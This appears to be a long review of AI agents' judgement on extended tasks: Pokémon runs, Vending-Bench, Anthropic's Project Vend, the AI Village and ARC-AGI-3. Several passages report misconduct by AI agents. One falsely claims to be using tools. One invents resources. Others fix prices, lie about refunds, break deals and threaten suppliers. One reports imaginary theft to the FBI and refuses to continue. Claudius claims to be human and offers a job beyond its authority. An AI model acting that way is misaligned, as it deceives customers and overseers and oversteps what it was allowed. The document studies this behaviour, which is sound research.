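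Other changes during the project made the game harder. Hershey removed the second copy of Claude, some general advice in the prompt, and hints that helped the model interpret the screen. But before Opus 4.5 succeeded in the Team Rocket Hideout, he changed how the harness handled the spinning floor tiles there, which made that maze somewhat easier.

Let P(model, harness) stand for how well a model does with a given harness. The stream compares Opus 4.7 on the new harness with Opus 4.6 on the old one, and the difference between them has two parts:

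P(4.7, new) − P(4.6, old) = [P(4.7, new) − P(4.6, new)] + [P(4.6, new) − P(4.6, old)]

The first bracket is the effect of the model and the second is the effect of the harness. Calculating either effect requires a run of Opus 4.6 on the new harness, and Bradshaw and his friend know of no such run. A full game takes too much time and money to repeat for every combination of model and harness.

The zoom tool probably wasn't decisive, because Opus 4.7 could see the switches without it and rarely used it at the critical points. The extra button presses may have mattered more. They let the model escape from random battles in fewer steps, which left more of its context window for the puzzles.

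Luck is another problem, because each of the last three releases had only one long run. Earlier Claude models had often used an ability called Dig to escape from a cave when they were confused, which reset the puzzles. Opus 4.7 happened to throw away the item that teaches Dig. One viewer thought this was important luck. Another thought Dig would only have slowed it down, because its notes were good enough for it to solve the puzzles again.

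Opus 4.5 took about 200,000 steps to reach Victory Road, and Opus 4.6 took about 30,000. Most of the difference comes from Silph Co. and Cinnabar Mansion, where Opus 4.5 spent 162,000 steps. It took about 37,000 steps on the rest of the route, which isn't far above Opus 4.6's total. So Opus 4.6 was only a little faster when things went well, and its main advantage was avoiding two very long delays. This is the kind of improvement we're looking for, but two delays in a single run are weak evidence of a trend.

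### What the models already knew

Later models have needed less help. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announced that Fable 5 had finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of *Red*, from screenshots alone, with no map, navigation aids or information from the game's memory. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the same game even with extra tools. The announcement doesn't give the number of steps or attempts.

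qingze tried to replicate this with a harness of about 800 lines of code and a Chinese translation of *FireRed*. Fable 5 won the first badge in 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. But its notes mentioned an item called Oak's Parcel 141 turns before the item appeared in the game, even though the prompt told it not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon. It had evidently learned the plot from guides in its training data. In another game, *Pokémon Crystal*, it knew the general goals but not the details, and it failed to cross a single road in 763 turns and three attempts.

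As in the Wikipedia game, knowing more can make a model look more sensible than it is. In *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze therefore gave Fable 5 a fan-made game from January 2026, for which it was very unlikely to have read a guide. qingze kept the model, the harness and the 2,000-turn limit the same as before.

| Measure | *FireRed* | Fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in human playing time | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
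| Uses of the word "blocked" in the model's text | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Repeated screenshots | 8% | 11% |
| Tokens written per turn | 257 | 461 |

Fable 5 was lost. It walked past a healing centre at turn 456, but when a character gave it a task there about 1,100 turns later, it went back to its starting base instead. It wasn't stuck in a tight loop, since repeated screenshots rose only slightly.

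The model also acted sensibly at times. After losing to another character, it wrote a plan, trained its team and won the rematch. It also noted that it should try another approach if the same dialogue kept appearing. *Fable 5 plays Pokemon Sapphire vision only*, by qingze, describes a separate run of *Pokémon Sapphire* in which the model wrote itself the rule that an identical screenshot means something has blocked the move.

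These are single runs, and the fan-made game starts with a harder maze than *FireRed* does, so we can't attribute the whole difference to memorised guides. The harness probably also helped keep repetition low. Its prompt included instructions to try something different after a few failures and to treat the model's own notes as guesses. qingze had added the second instruction after a small model wrote a note that all movement directions failed and relied on it for more than 1,800 turns.

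### The Gemini and GPT runs

Claude was the last of the three best-known model families to finish a Pokémon game. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed *Pokémon Blue*, which is nearly identical to *Red*, in May 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 finished *Red* later that year in 6,470 steps, fewer than Opus 4.5 spent walking around Erika's gym.

But the harnesses were very different. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a comparison from April 2025, gives about 68,000 actions for Gemini and 215,000 for Claude. Gemini's harness supplied more detailed labels and a text map that filled in as the model explored. With the map, Gemini could skip much of the looking and remembering that Claude found so hard. The harness's developer, who doesn't work for Google, was also still changing it during the run. A step could also mean different things in different projects.

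In *Research Notes*, an anonymous experimenter describes running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Hershey's basic harness. The experimenter already knew that results depended heavily on the harness and tools, but appreciated this much more after trying to run the game.

Gemini's times may show the same thing. Its first completed run took 813 hours, but researchers usually quote 406.5 hours, which *SpeedrunBench* (2026), a study of agents that try to finish games quickly, gives as the result of two attempts. If the lower figure is from the second attempt, as seems likely, the time halved without a new model.

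The later runs are more informative because the developers gradually removed the help. About two months before Claude's win, Gemini finished *Blue* without the map, the ready-made agents for pathfinding and boulder puzzles, or the advance information about which squares were passable. Bradshaw and his friend consider that harness comparable to Claude's, although Gemini could still write its own pathfinding programs. With a fairly minimal harness, GPT-5.1 finished *Crystal*, a longer game than *Red*, in 108 hours, about three times as long as a person needs.

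All three families have therefore moved towards finishing with less help. This is better evidence of progress than the order in which they first won, because a weaker harness can't be the reason a newer model succeeds. But it doesn't show whether the models recovered from mistakes better or just saw and remembered more.

An AI system can also finish the game without a language model in charge. Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, reports that a system called Jev did so in under a week by picking from lists of choices. Claude Opus 5 coached it when it got stuck.

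### Testing the model and the harness separately

Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *The PokeAgent Challenge*. They describe each system by what it shows the model about the game, which tools it provides, how it stores memories, how it gives feedback on actions, and whether the model was trained for the task. They then ran several models on one harness and compared that harness with harnesses built for programming.

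To keep the cost down, the test covered only the opening of *Pokémon Emerald*, up to the first gym. The table shows the time to reach the gym in hours and minutes.

| Player | Time |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 0:18 |
| Winning competition entry | 0:40 |
| Average person | 1:22 |
| Best entry that relied purely on a language model | 1:29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash on the organisers' harness | about 2:24 |
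| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the organisers' harness | 6:25 to 20:45 |

The winning team used a language model to break the route into parts and write a program for each, then used reinforcement learning to train a faster system from those programs. GPT-5.2 ranked between the Gemini models and Claude on the organisers' harness.

With no harness, frontier models made practically no progress. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in dialogue. Models did better at first with programming harnesses such as Claude Code, but over thousands of decisions they lost track of their progress. The organisers' harness includes a separate agent that checks the results of actions and calls for a new strategy when play is going badly. With this harness, models that had failed without such support could reach the gym.

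So the harness largely determined whether a model could finish, but the model still made a large difference to how long it took. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed roughly three to nine times as long as Gemini 3 Flash with the same support. Some of that gap may come from slow responses rather than bad decisions, because in this setup the game keeps running while the model thinks.

Karten and colleagues also found that model families failed in different ways. Some stuck to a plan for too long, while others kept switching goals. On the stream, two models from the same family, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, had shown much the same contrast.

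The design is right for our question, but the models compared come from different families instead of being successive releases of one family. The harness also does some of the failure detection, as it did for the *AndroidWorld* agents. A better test would run Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 several times each on the same harness, with the checking agent switched off, and count how often each got stuck and how long it took to get out.

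Comparisons with people also need care, since people get stuck in these games too. Some children who played *Red* couldn't leave the first room because they didn't know to stand on the mat and press down. *SpeedrunBench*, by contrast, compares agents with record holders. Claude Opus 5 reached the first badge in *Blue* after 160,021 frames of game time, about four times the human record. In *Emerald*, the average person took more than four times as long as the best speedrunner. If the ratio is similar in *Blue*, Opus 5 now gets through the opening in about as much game time as an ordinary player, though it has probably read guides to the game.

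## Do newer models stay sensible when left to run a business or a project?

An agent that gets stuck in Pokémon can't advance the story until it finds the way forward. Running a business gives much vaguer feedback. Sales can fall for many reasons, some problems go away if the owner waits a day, and a bad decision may cost nothing for weeks. An agent with poor judgement can therefore do a lot of damage without ever repeating itself.

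### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025), the founders of the AI agent testing company Andon Labs, had language models run a simulated vending machine business. They chose this business because each part is easy. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It looks up products with a search engine, orders them from wholesalers by email, and directs a second agent that stocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the agent can skip to the next morning when it has nothing to do.

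A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for 10 days in a row. Most runs use about 25 million tokens, but the model can read only the latest 30,000 and has to rely on its saved notes for anything older.

A program works out each day's sales of a product roughly as

sales = base sales × price effect × weekday × month × weather × variety

and then adds some random noise. The agent never sees this formula, but a careful shopkeeper could infer parts of it from the sales figures.

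Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and scored each run by the agent's final net worth, counting both cash and unsold stock. For comparison, one person who knew nothing about the test did the same job through a chat window for five hours. The table shows some of the results.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
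| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Sonnet made money in only three of its five runs. The other two ended with between $476 and $500, so given its overall average, the three profitable runs must have averaged about $3,370. In the best one, the model tracked how fast each product sold and worked out that weekends were busier, which the person never did. The person got through only 67 simulated days, a little over half as many as a typical Sonnet run, but even allowing for that, Sonnet ran the business better when things went well. The person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they played, which is believable but can't be checked with only one run.

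### From a late delivery to the FBI

Sonnet's shortest run went wrong over a delivery. Wholesalers confirmed each order with an email that gave the expected date of arrival. The model assumed that the goods would be there first thing that morning, although they could arrive later in the day. It then went through these steps:

1. It told the second agent to stock the machine. The goods weren't there, so the second agent reported errors.
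2. It concluded that the system had failed. It also got the rules wrong and believed that 10 days without a sale would end the business, when only 10 days of unpaid fees would.
3. It searched for a support team, which didn't exist, and emailed an imaginary executive team about the emergency.
4. At message 245, it announced that the business was closing.
5. The simulation went on charging $2 a day. The model treated the charges as theft and, at message 359, reported them to the FBI's cybercrime division.
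6. When the harness told it to carry on, it replied that the business was dead. It did nothing useful for the remaining 700 or so messages.

The business was fine. The model still had $476 and only needed to wait for the email saying the goods had arrived, or check the storeroom again that afternoon.

The model met the first part of our working definition of common sense, since it noticed at once that stocking had failed. But it got the inference badly wrong. It kept changing course because of the same mistake, so a program that counts repeated actions would have flagged little until the model had already given up.

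Most of the failures that Backlund and Petersson examined began with this misreading, but the models reacted to it differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and decided the supplier had cheated it. It then sent a threat every day, with a deadline that shrank from 30 days to one second. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it had about half its money left. In its worst run, o3-mini began to write that it was using a tool without actually using it, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

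Models rarely recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash did in one run, more than 800 messages after declaring that the business had failed. It reread an email that had been in its inbox for most of the run, noticed that the email had come after its attempt to stock the machine, and worked out that the goods had been there ever since. It then stocked the machine and made some sales.

### Was a full context window to blame?

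Backlund and Petersson checked whether the models broke down because their memory had filled up. For each of nine models, they compared the average day sales stopped with the average day its memory filled. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before. The correlation between the two dates was only 0.167, and they concluded that growing input couldn't fully explain the breakdowns.

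The correlation alone is weak evidence. With nine models, its 95% interval runs from about −0.56 to +0.75 (by the usual Fisher approximation), so the true correlation could be moderately negative, zero or strongly positive. The timing is more persuasive. If long input were the main problem, the models should have got worse while the input was growing, yet several carried on for weeks after it stopped growing.

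Lost records could still have contributed. Seven of the nine models stopped selling only after their memory had filled and the harness had started dropping old messages. But GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens of memory than with 10,000, and we'd expect the opposite if forgetting were the main cause. Forgetting also doesn't explain the misread delivery date, because the models had the date and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

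### Scores on Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs released a harder version, Vending-Bench 2, in November 2025. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the leaderboard, some suppliers now try to cheat the agent, some deliveries come late or never, and customers demand refunds. Each run lasts a simulated year, and the score is the money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* adds that the model has a context limit of 69,000 tokens, has tools for notes and reminders, and pays $100 per million tokens it writes. Scores from the two versions therefore aren't comparable.

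The table's results for two Claude releases come from Andon Labs' posts *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The Opus 4.6 results come from Futurism, the Opus 5 results from TechFeed, and the GPT results from *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*.

| Model | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro |
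| GPT-5.3-Codex | spring 2026 | $5,940 |
| GPT-5.4 | spring 2026 | $6,144 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | much worse than earlier Opus and Sonnet models |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | below Opus 4.7, then the best model, at every reasoning setting |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182, a new record |

The best score has clearly risen, but newer models don't always do better. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both came out after Opus 4.7 and did worse. The $204 difference between the two GPT models is too small to mean much with five runs each.

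Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, more than five times what Opus 5 made. Only one person has a measured score, and it comes from the original version. That person gained $344 in 67 days, and at that pace would have finished a full year with about $2,400. The comparison is crude because the versions differ and the person would probably have got faster with practice, but it suggests that Opus 5 already runs a vending machine better than a beginner would. Beginners have common sense too, so most of the gap between Opus 5 and $63,000 probably reflects a lack of business skill.

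### Did the collapses stop?

A rising average isn't enough to show whether newer models stay sensible. In the original test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average would have risen from $2,218 to about $3,370 if it had avoided its two failed runs, even with no improvement in how it traded. The average would also have risen if its good runs had become more profitable and it had failed just as often. Someone would have to publish the individual runs to show which of these changes had occurred.

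In Andon Labs' account, Opus 4.8 kept its business going but ran it badly. It sent roughly 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and it often left the machine mostly empty. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. That might be reasonable, since it works out to about twice a week over a simulated year, but the model also kept a dozen overlapping notes with names such as "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE". Andon Labs was surprised because it associated these failures with much weaker models.

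Andon Labs' best guess is that Opus 4.8 thought too much. At the highest reasoning setting, the model used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 did, filled its context window more often, and so had its history compressed more than twice as often. At a lower setting it did much better, though still not as well as Opus 4.7. This fits what Chen and colleagues found about compression, but the lower setting changed both the amount of thinking and the number of compressions, so the improvement can't be attributed to compression alone. If the fee for output covers reasoning, the extra thinking also cost the model money directly. The explanation is less convincing as a general one because Andon Labs found that Fable 5 scored about the same at every setting.

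Profit is also an imperfect measure of judgement because the simulation rewards dishonesty. Andon Labs caught Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview fixing prices and lying about refunds. Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often, showed none of the other deception, and earned less. But honesty can't explain the whole drop, since falling for scams is unrelated to honesty. Fable 5 went back to misleading suppliers and still earned less than Opus 4.7. The models often write that they know they are in a simulation, and Fable 5 used this to justify skipping a payment to a customer. We can't be sure that they would treat real customers the same way.

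### Competing against other models

In the Arena version of Vending-Bench, several models run vending machines in the same area and can email one another. Customers almost always buy the cheapest option. In one of the clearest lapses of common sense in the series, Opus 4.8 priced its Coke well above its competitors' and refused to lower the price even when sales stopped, calling this "premium positioning" in its reasoning. It had the sales figures, and the remedy was obvious. *What happens when AI runs a store*, published in Sources, reports that GPT-5.5 won one round simply by charging less.

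TechFeed reports that in the July 2026 Arena results, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about $7,400, Opus 5 about $7,000 and Kimi K3 about $3,200. (The $11,182 that puts Opus 5 first in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) is its score from playing alone.) Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its competitors, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one.

The dishonesty gained Opus 5 little. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Ignoring refund requests therefore saved Opus 5 only about $100 per run. In one run it reasoned that there was no clear penalty for ignoring them, which was correct in the simulation. A real shop that did this would lose its customers, so the test rewarded behavior that a sensible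 owner would avoid.

### Claude runs a real shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs also let Claude run a shop for staff in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first phase, which Anthropic made public in June 2025, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the name Claudius. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's post *Project Vend*, were to make a profit from popular products and not to order far more than it could store. Claudius could take notes, search the web, set prices and talk to customers on Slack, but it lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an account of the second phase, reports that during the first, employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

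The second phase went much better, and by the end the shop rarely had a loss-making week. But Anthropic had changed nearly everything:

- The model was now Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5.
- The inventory system always showed what Claudius had paid for each item.
- New tools let it keep customer records, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering.
- It had new instructions and two AI colleagues, a chief executive and an agent that made branded merchandise.

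The customers' behaviour had changed too, because staff were growing tired of pressing for discounts. As with the Pokémon stream, nobody reports running the old model in the new set-up, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better models.

In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, Anthropic instructed it to look up both before replying, and counts this simple procedure among the most effective changes. A sensible shopkeeper would have checked without being told, so part of the improvement came from people at Anthropic putting their own judgement into the instructions.

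The AI chief executive, named Seymour Cash, was much less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic says it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. The two sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". Each message was worded differently, but none helped the shop, and neither agent ended the exchange. Anthropic eventually solved this with firmer instructions.

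Some of the remaining mistakes are better evidence of poor common sense than others. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract to sell onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Few human shopkeepers would know that a 1958 US law forbids this. But when an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then offered the employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage and which it had no authority to offer. It also accepted one person's unsupported claim that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive.

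Claudius had become fairly competent with honest customers but was still easy to fool. Anthropic blames its gullibility largely on training that makes models eager to help. The *Wall Street Journal* tried the shop in its newsroom, where reporters were looking for ways to get things free. Futurism reports that it went broke after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. We can't judge how Claudius would cope with strangers from good weeks in an office where people have lost interest in tricking it.

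### Open-ended projects in the AI Village

AI Digest runs the AI Village, where agents from several companies work on goals that are less clearly defined than running a shop, such as raising money for charity or finding readers for a blog. The agents have to decide for themselves what to do. Each has its own computer, internet access and a Google account, and they all share a chat. Between April and December 2025, 19 models worked on 16 goals, for 20 to 80 hours each.

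Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes what the earlier models did when they got stuck. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks failing to list a product for sale because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It decided that the software was broken and that Gemini was trapped, and it published a plea for help, so the organisers had to step in. OpenAI's o3 tended to drop the assigned goal and work on spreadsheets instead. It also invented a list of 93 contacts and convinced the other agents that the list existed, which wasted more than eight hours of everyone's time.

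Tekofsky found that models released in late 2025 mostly avoided these failures. GPT-5.2 didn't abandon its goals or invent resources, as o3 had. Gemini 3 Pro kept working through setbacks without expressing despair. Claude Opus 4.5 worked nearly twice as fast as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, finishing 18 exhibits for an online museum to the older model's eight. But the newer agents still sometimes lacked judgement. When asked to empty its inbox, Gemini 3 Pro archived every email at once. The newer agents also often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks.

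This comparison is limited because the late-2025 models had been in the Village for only a few weeks, while some of the older ones had had months to go wrong. Each model also runs as a single copy with its own accumulated memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro had filled its notes with reports of software bugs, so it expected the next misclick to be a bug too. Tekofsky says a fresh copy might never have developed this belief. Gemini 3 Pro started without those notes, which may explain some of its composure. Opus 4.5's faster pace mainly shows skill rather than common sense, since much of the older models' trouble came from using a mouse badly.

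### The charity fundraiser, a year later

In 2026 the organisers set the first goal again, raising money for charity. The 2025 agents had raised about $2,000. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, reports that the newer ones raised $510, although they produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz.

In 2025, GPT-4.1 kept looping and GPT-4o kept falling idle. GPT-5.4 did neither, but it repeatedly searched the Village's history, which Tekofsky compares to refreshing a mailbox to avoid being given new work. This repetition was harder to recognise than the earlier looping because it looked like a task.

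Gemini 3.1 sensibly noted that agents on a social network for AIs were repeating themselves and that it should stay out of those threads. When it later compressed its memory, the note became a warning that the threads would cause "context collapse within the simulation". It kept avoiding the right threads, but for a reason that no longer made sense, and another agent reading the notes might well have drawn the wrong conclusions.

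The agents' worst decision was to aim most of their promotion at other AI agents, who are unlikely to donate. Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on a small blogging site for agents. Producing that much text and keeping it going takes skill, but a human fundraiser would probably have tried elsewhere after the first few dozen comments brought in no money.

The fall from $2,000 to $510 is weak evidence of whether the models have become more or less sensible. In 2025, people could write in the agents' chat, where they encouraged the agents and helped them out of trouble, and the people who followed along were also the main donors. By 2026, only agents could use the chat, fewer people were watching, and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The earlier total therefore depended a good deal on human judgement, as well as on the luck of being first.

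## Do newer models show common sense in environments they have not met before?

An agent that already knows how to solve a task never has to notice that it is on the wrong track, so it can look sensible on familiar tasks and foolish on unfamiliar ones. Marcus and Davis would expect this pattern, and Fable 5's Pokémon runs suggested it.

Keeping a test secret doesn't fully solve this problem. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer can prepare a model for a test it has never seen. The developer has the model generate and solve tasks that resemble the public examples, then trains it on the reasoning behind the solutions that a program confirms. After millions of rounds, the model has practised on tasks very similar to the secret ones.

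The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and infers the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. The prompt gave the colours as numbers without a key, yet Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. The model had evidently met the format before, but we can't tell from this how much that raised its score.

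### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, has 135 handmade games. The foundation keeps 110 of them private and deliberately made these different from the public ones. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of squares in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nothing moves between turns. There are no instructions and no stated goal, so the player has to find out what each action does, guess what counts as winning, and make a plan. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

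The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. For each completed level,

level score = (person's actions ÷ agent's actions)²

with a limit slightly above 1. An unfinished level scores 0. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels whose scores are S₁ to S₅,

game score = (S₁ + 2S₂ + 3S₃ + 4S₄ + 5S₅) ÷ 15

If a person finishes a level in 20 actions, an agent that wastes 20 actions in a loop and then plays as well as the person scores (20/40)², or 25%. Getting stuck therefore lowers the score sharply even if the agent recovers. The foundation ends the attempt once the agent has taken five times as many actions as the person, when finishing the level would score at most 4%.

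Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. It says on this basis that humans can solve 100% of the games, but an average person might not be able to finish them all. The human figure for a level is roughly the median among people who completed it, so it excludes those who never did.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. That is less than a tenth of the 6.7% (1/15 of the points) that an agent earns for finishing only the first of five levels at a person's pace.

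### Two actions and no plan

To find out why, the foundation reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18%. According to its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person then checked the findings.

In the game cd82, the player has to reproduce a target picture by turning a container of paint to the right angle and then dipping it. Opus 4.7 had identified the action that rotated the container by step 4 and the one that applied the paint by step 6. It only had to combine the two, but it never did, and it scored 0%. GPT-5.5 did no better, having guessed that cd82 worked like a sand simulation or the colour-filling puzzle Flood-It.

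Opus 4.7 noticed what its actions did but failed to draw the obvious inference. ARC Prize calls this mistake "true local effect, false world model" and found it more often than any other mistake.

GPT-5.5's mistake in cd82 is of a second type, in which a model confuses an unfamiliar game with one it knows. It also played ls20, a game about combining keys, as if it were Breakout. Knowing other games can therefore hurt as well as help, because the model wastes actions on a theory based on the wrong game.

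In the third type, a model beats a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions using the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing things, but the model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. A person might easily start with the same theory, but would probably drop it once the clicks stopped working.

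Opus 4.7 quickly settled on one theory of how a game worked and stuck to it, while GPT-5.5 considered many, sometimes including the right one, without committing to any. In ar25, GPT-5.5 identified the game's central mirror effect, then moved on to comparing the game with Tetris, Frogger and Pong. A harness that told a struggling model to try something else might help Opus 4.7 but make GPT-5.5 worse. The comparison is rough, though, because ARC Prize doesn't count how often each mistake occurred, and GPT-5.5's reasoning comes from separate runs that prompted it to explain itself.

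### From under 1% to 100%

Opus 4.8 soon beat these scores with a record 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, and by November GPT-6.2 had reached 100%. But the harness also changed during this period. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses long histories.

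The table combines scores from the launch paper, ARC Prize's *Results*, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Date (2026) | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Standard | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | OpenAI's own, with reasoning kept | 38.3% |
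| Claude Opus 5 | July | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | not stated | 72.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | not stated | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | not stated | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | not stated | 100% |

On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, a very large gain for eight weeks. Many outlets reported a jump from 7.8% to 99.9%, but those two figures come from different harnesses, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

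Squaring makes the gain look a little more sudden than it was. If both models had finished every level at a steady pace, a score of 7.8% would mean taking about 3.6 times as many actions as a person, and 62.7% about 1.3 times as many. But much of the gain may have come from levels the older model never finished.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, told critics that harnesses built for the test are off limits but that general settings open to every customer are fair, The Decoder reports. That distinction seems right. People can remember why they made their earlier moves, so the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions they played under. With it, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result on the Standard harness. Lost records probably caused much of its remaining trouble on the Standard harness.

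With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. An agent that often got stuck could not do that. In a separate run with programming tools, it wrote one program for a maze game with guards and another to check its predictions against what happened, which is the kind of check Opus 4.7 needed in ka59.

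This is the best evidence so far for prediction (d), that gains carry over to unfamiliar settings. One reason for caution is that smaller models have made far less progress. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, released in November, at 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. We would expect this pattern if a model had practised heavily on the older puzzles without becoming more adaptable in general.

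The other is that developers have had months to train models on games like these. The foundation warned about such training in its launch paper, and testing models on its private games can't rule it out.

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) offers partial evidence from a different set of unfamiliar games. In each of its 70 games, the whole scene is a short string of text, and the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. In one, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 games and the newer Claude Opus 5 won 50. At least one person beat each game on a first attempt, but these people were mostly keen puzzle solvers, and some took more than an hour.

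Success on ARC-AGI-3 didn't fully carry over to DiG-bench. Opus 5 scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in a harness called Prime Agent, but on the 20 hardest DiG-bench games it did no better with Prime Agent than with a basic harness. Battleday and colleagues suspect that models do well on many short games because developers now train them in a vast range of similar environments. The researchers' runs ended in August, before GPT-6 Astra came out.

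### Practising a board game

ARC-AGI-3 games usually take a person minutes. To find out whether agents learn from their own failures, Epoch AI used a much longer game, the board game Earthborne Rangers. The player explores a wilderness, mostly by playing cards, and can achieve up to 21 objectives. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the part Epoch AI tested. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to know good strategies for it, and it requires very little spatial reasoning.

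To play the board game, the agent gets the rulebook, a card database and a map, and can keep notes. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes the first results, from July. Each model played 10 or 30 times, knowing that only the last fifth of its playthroughs would count. Scores stayed flat, far below the 20 objectives an experienced player had achieved. Newer models did a little better than those of a year earlier, but only because their scores started higher.

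One reason was poor tactics. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 often chased objectives without dealing with threats first, which shortened their days. Threats in the game cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets around 15 rounds a day, while random play gets 5.3. The two models got about 7.7, a quarter of the way from random to expert.

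The models also experimented too little. They repeated weak strategies for hours, which is a serious failure of common sense. Players build a deck before each playthrough, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. There are 32 broad types of deck, and the models could use most playthroughs to experiment, yet every model used a single type in at least half of its playthroughs. Opus 4.8 tried only a fifth to a quarter as many decks as the older Opus 4.1.

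Epoch AI then gave the agents all the advice that one experienced player could think of, but this added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. If the agents had merely lacked information, the advice should have closed most of the gap. On DiG-bench, by contrast, telling Gemini 3.1 Pro the rules raised its wins from 18 to 69 out of 70. The results probably differ because a DiG-bench player mainly needs to discover a rule, while the agents in Earthborne Rangers had the rulebook from the start. They had trouble deciding what mattered on a given turn, and they still had to decide that themselves after reading general advice.

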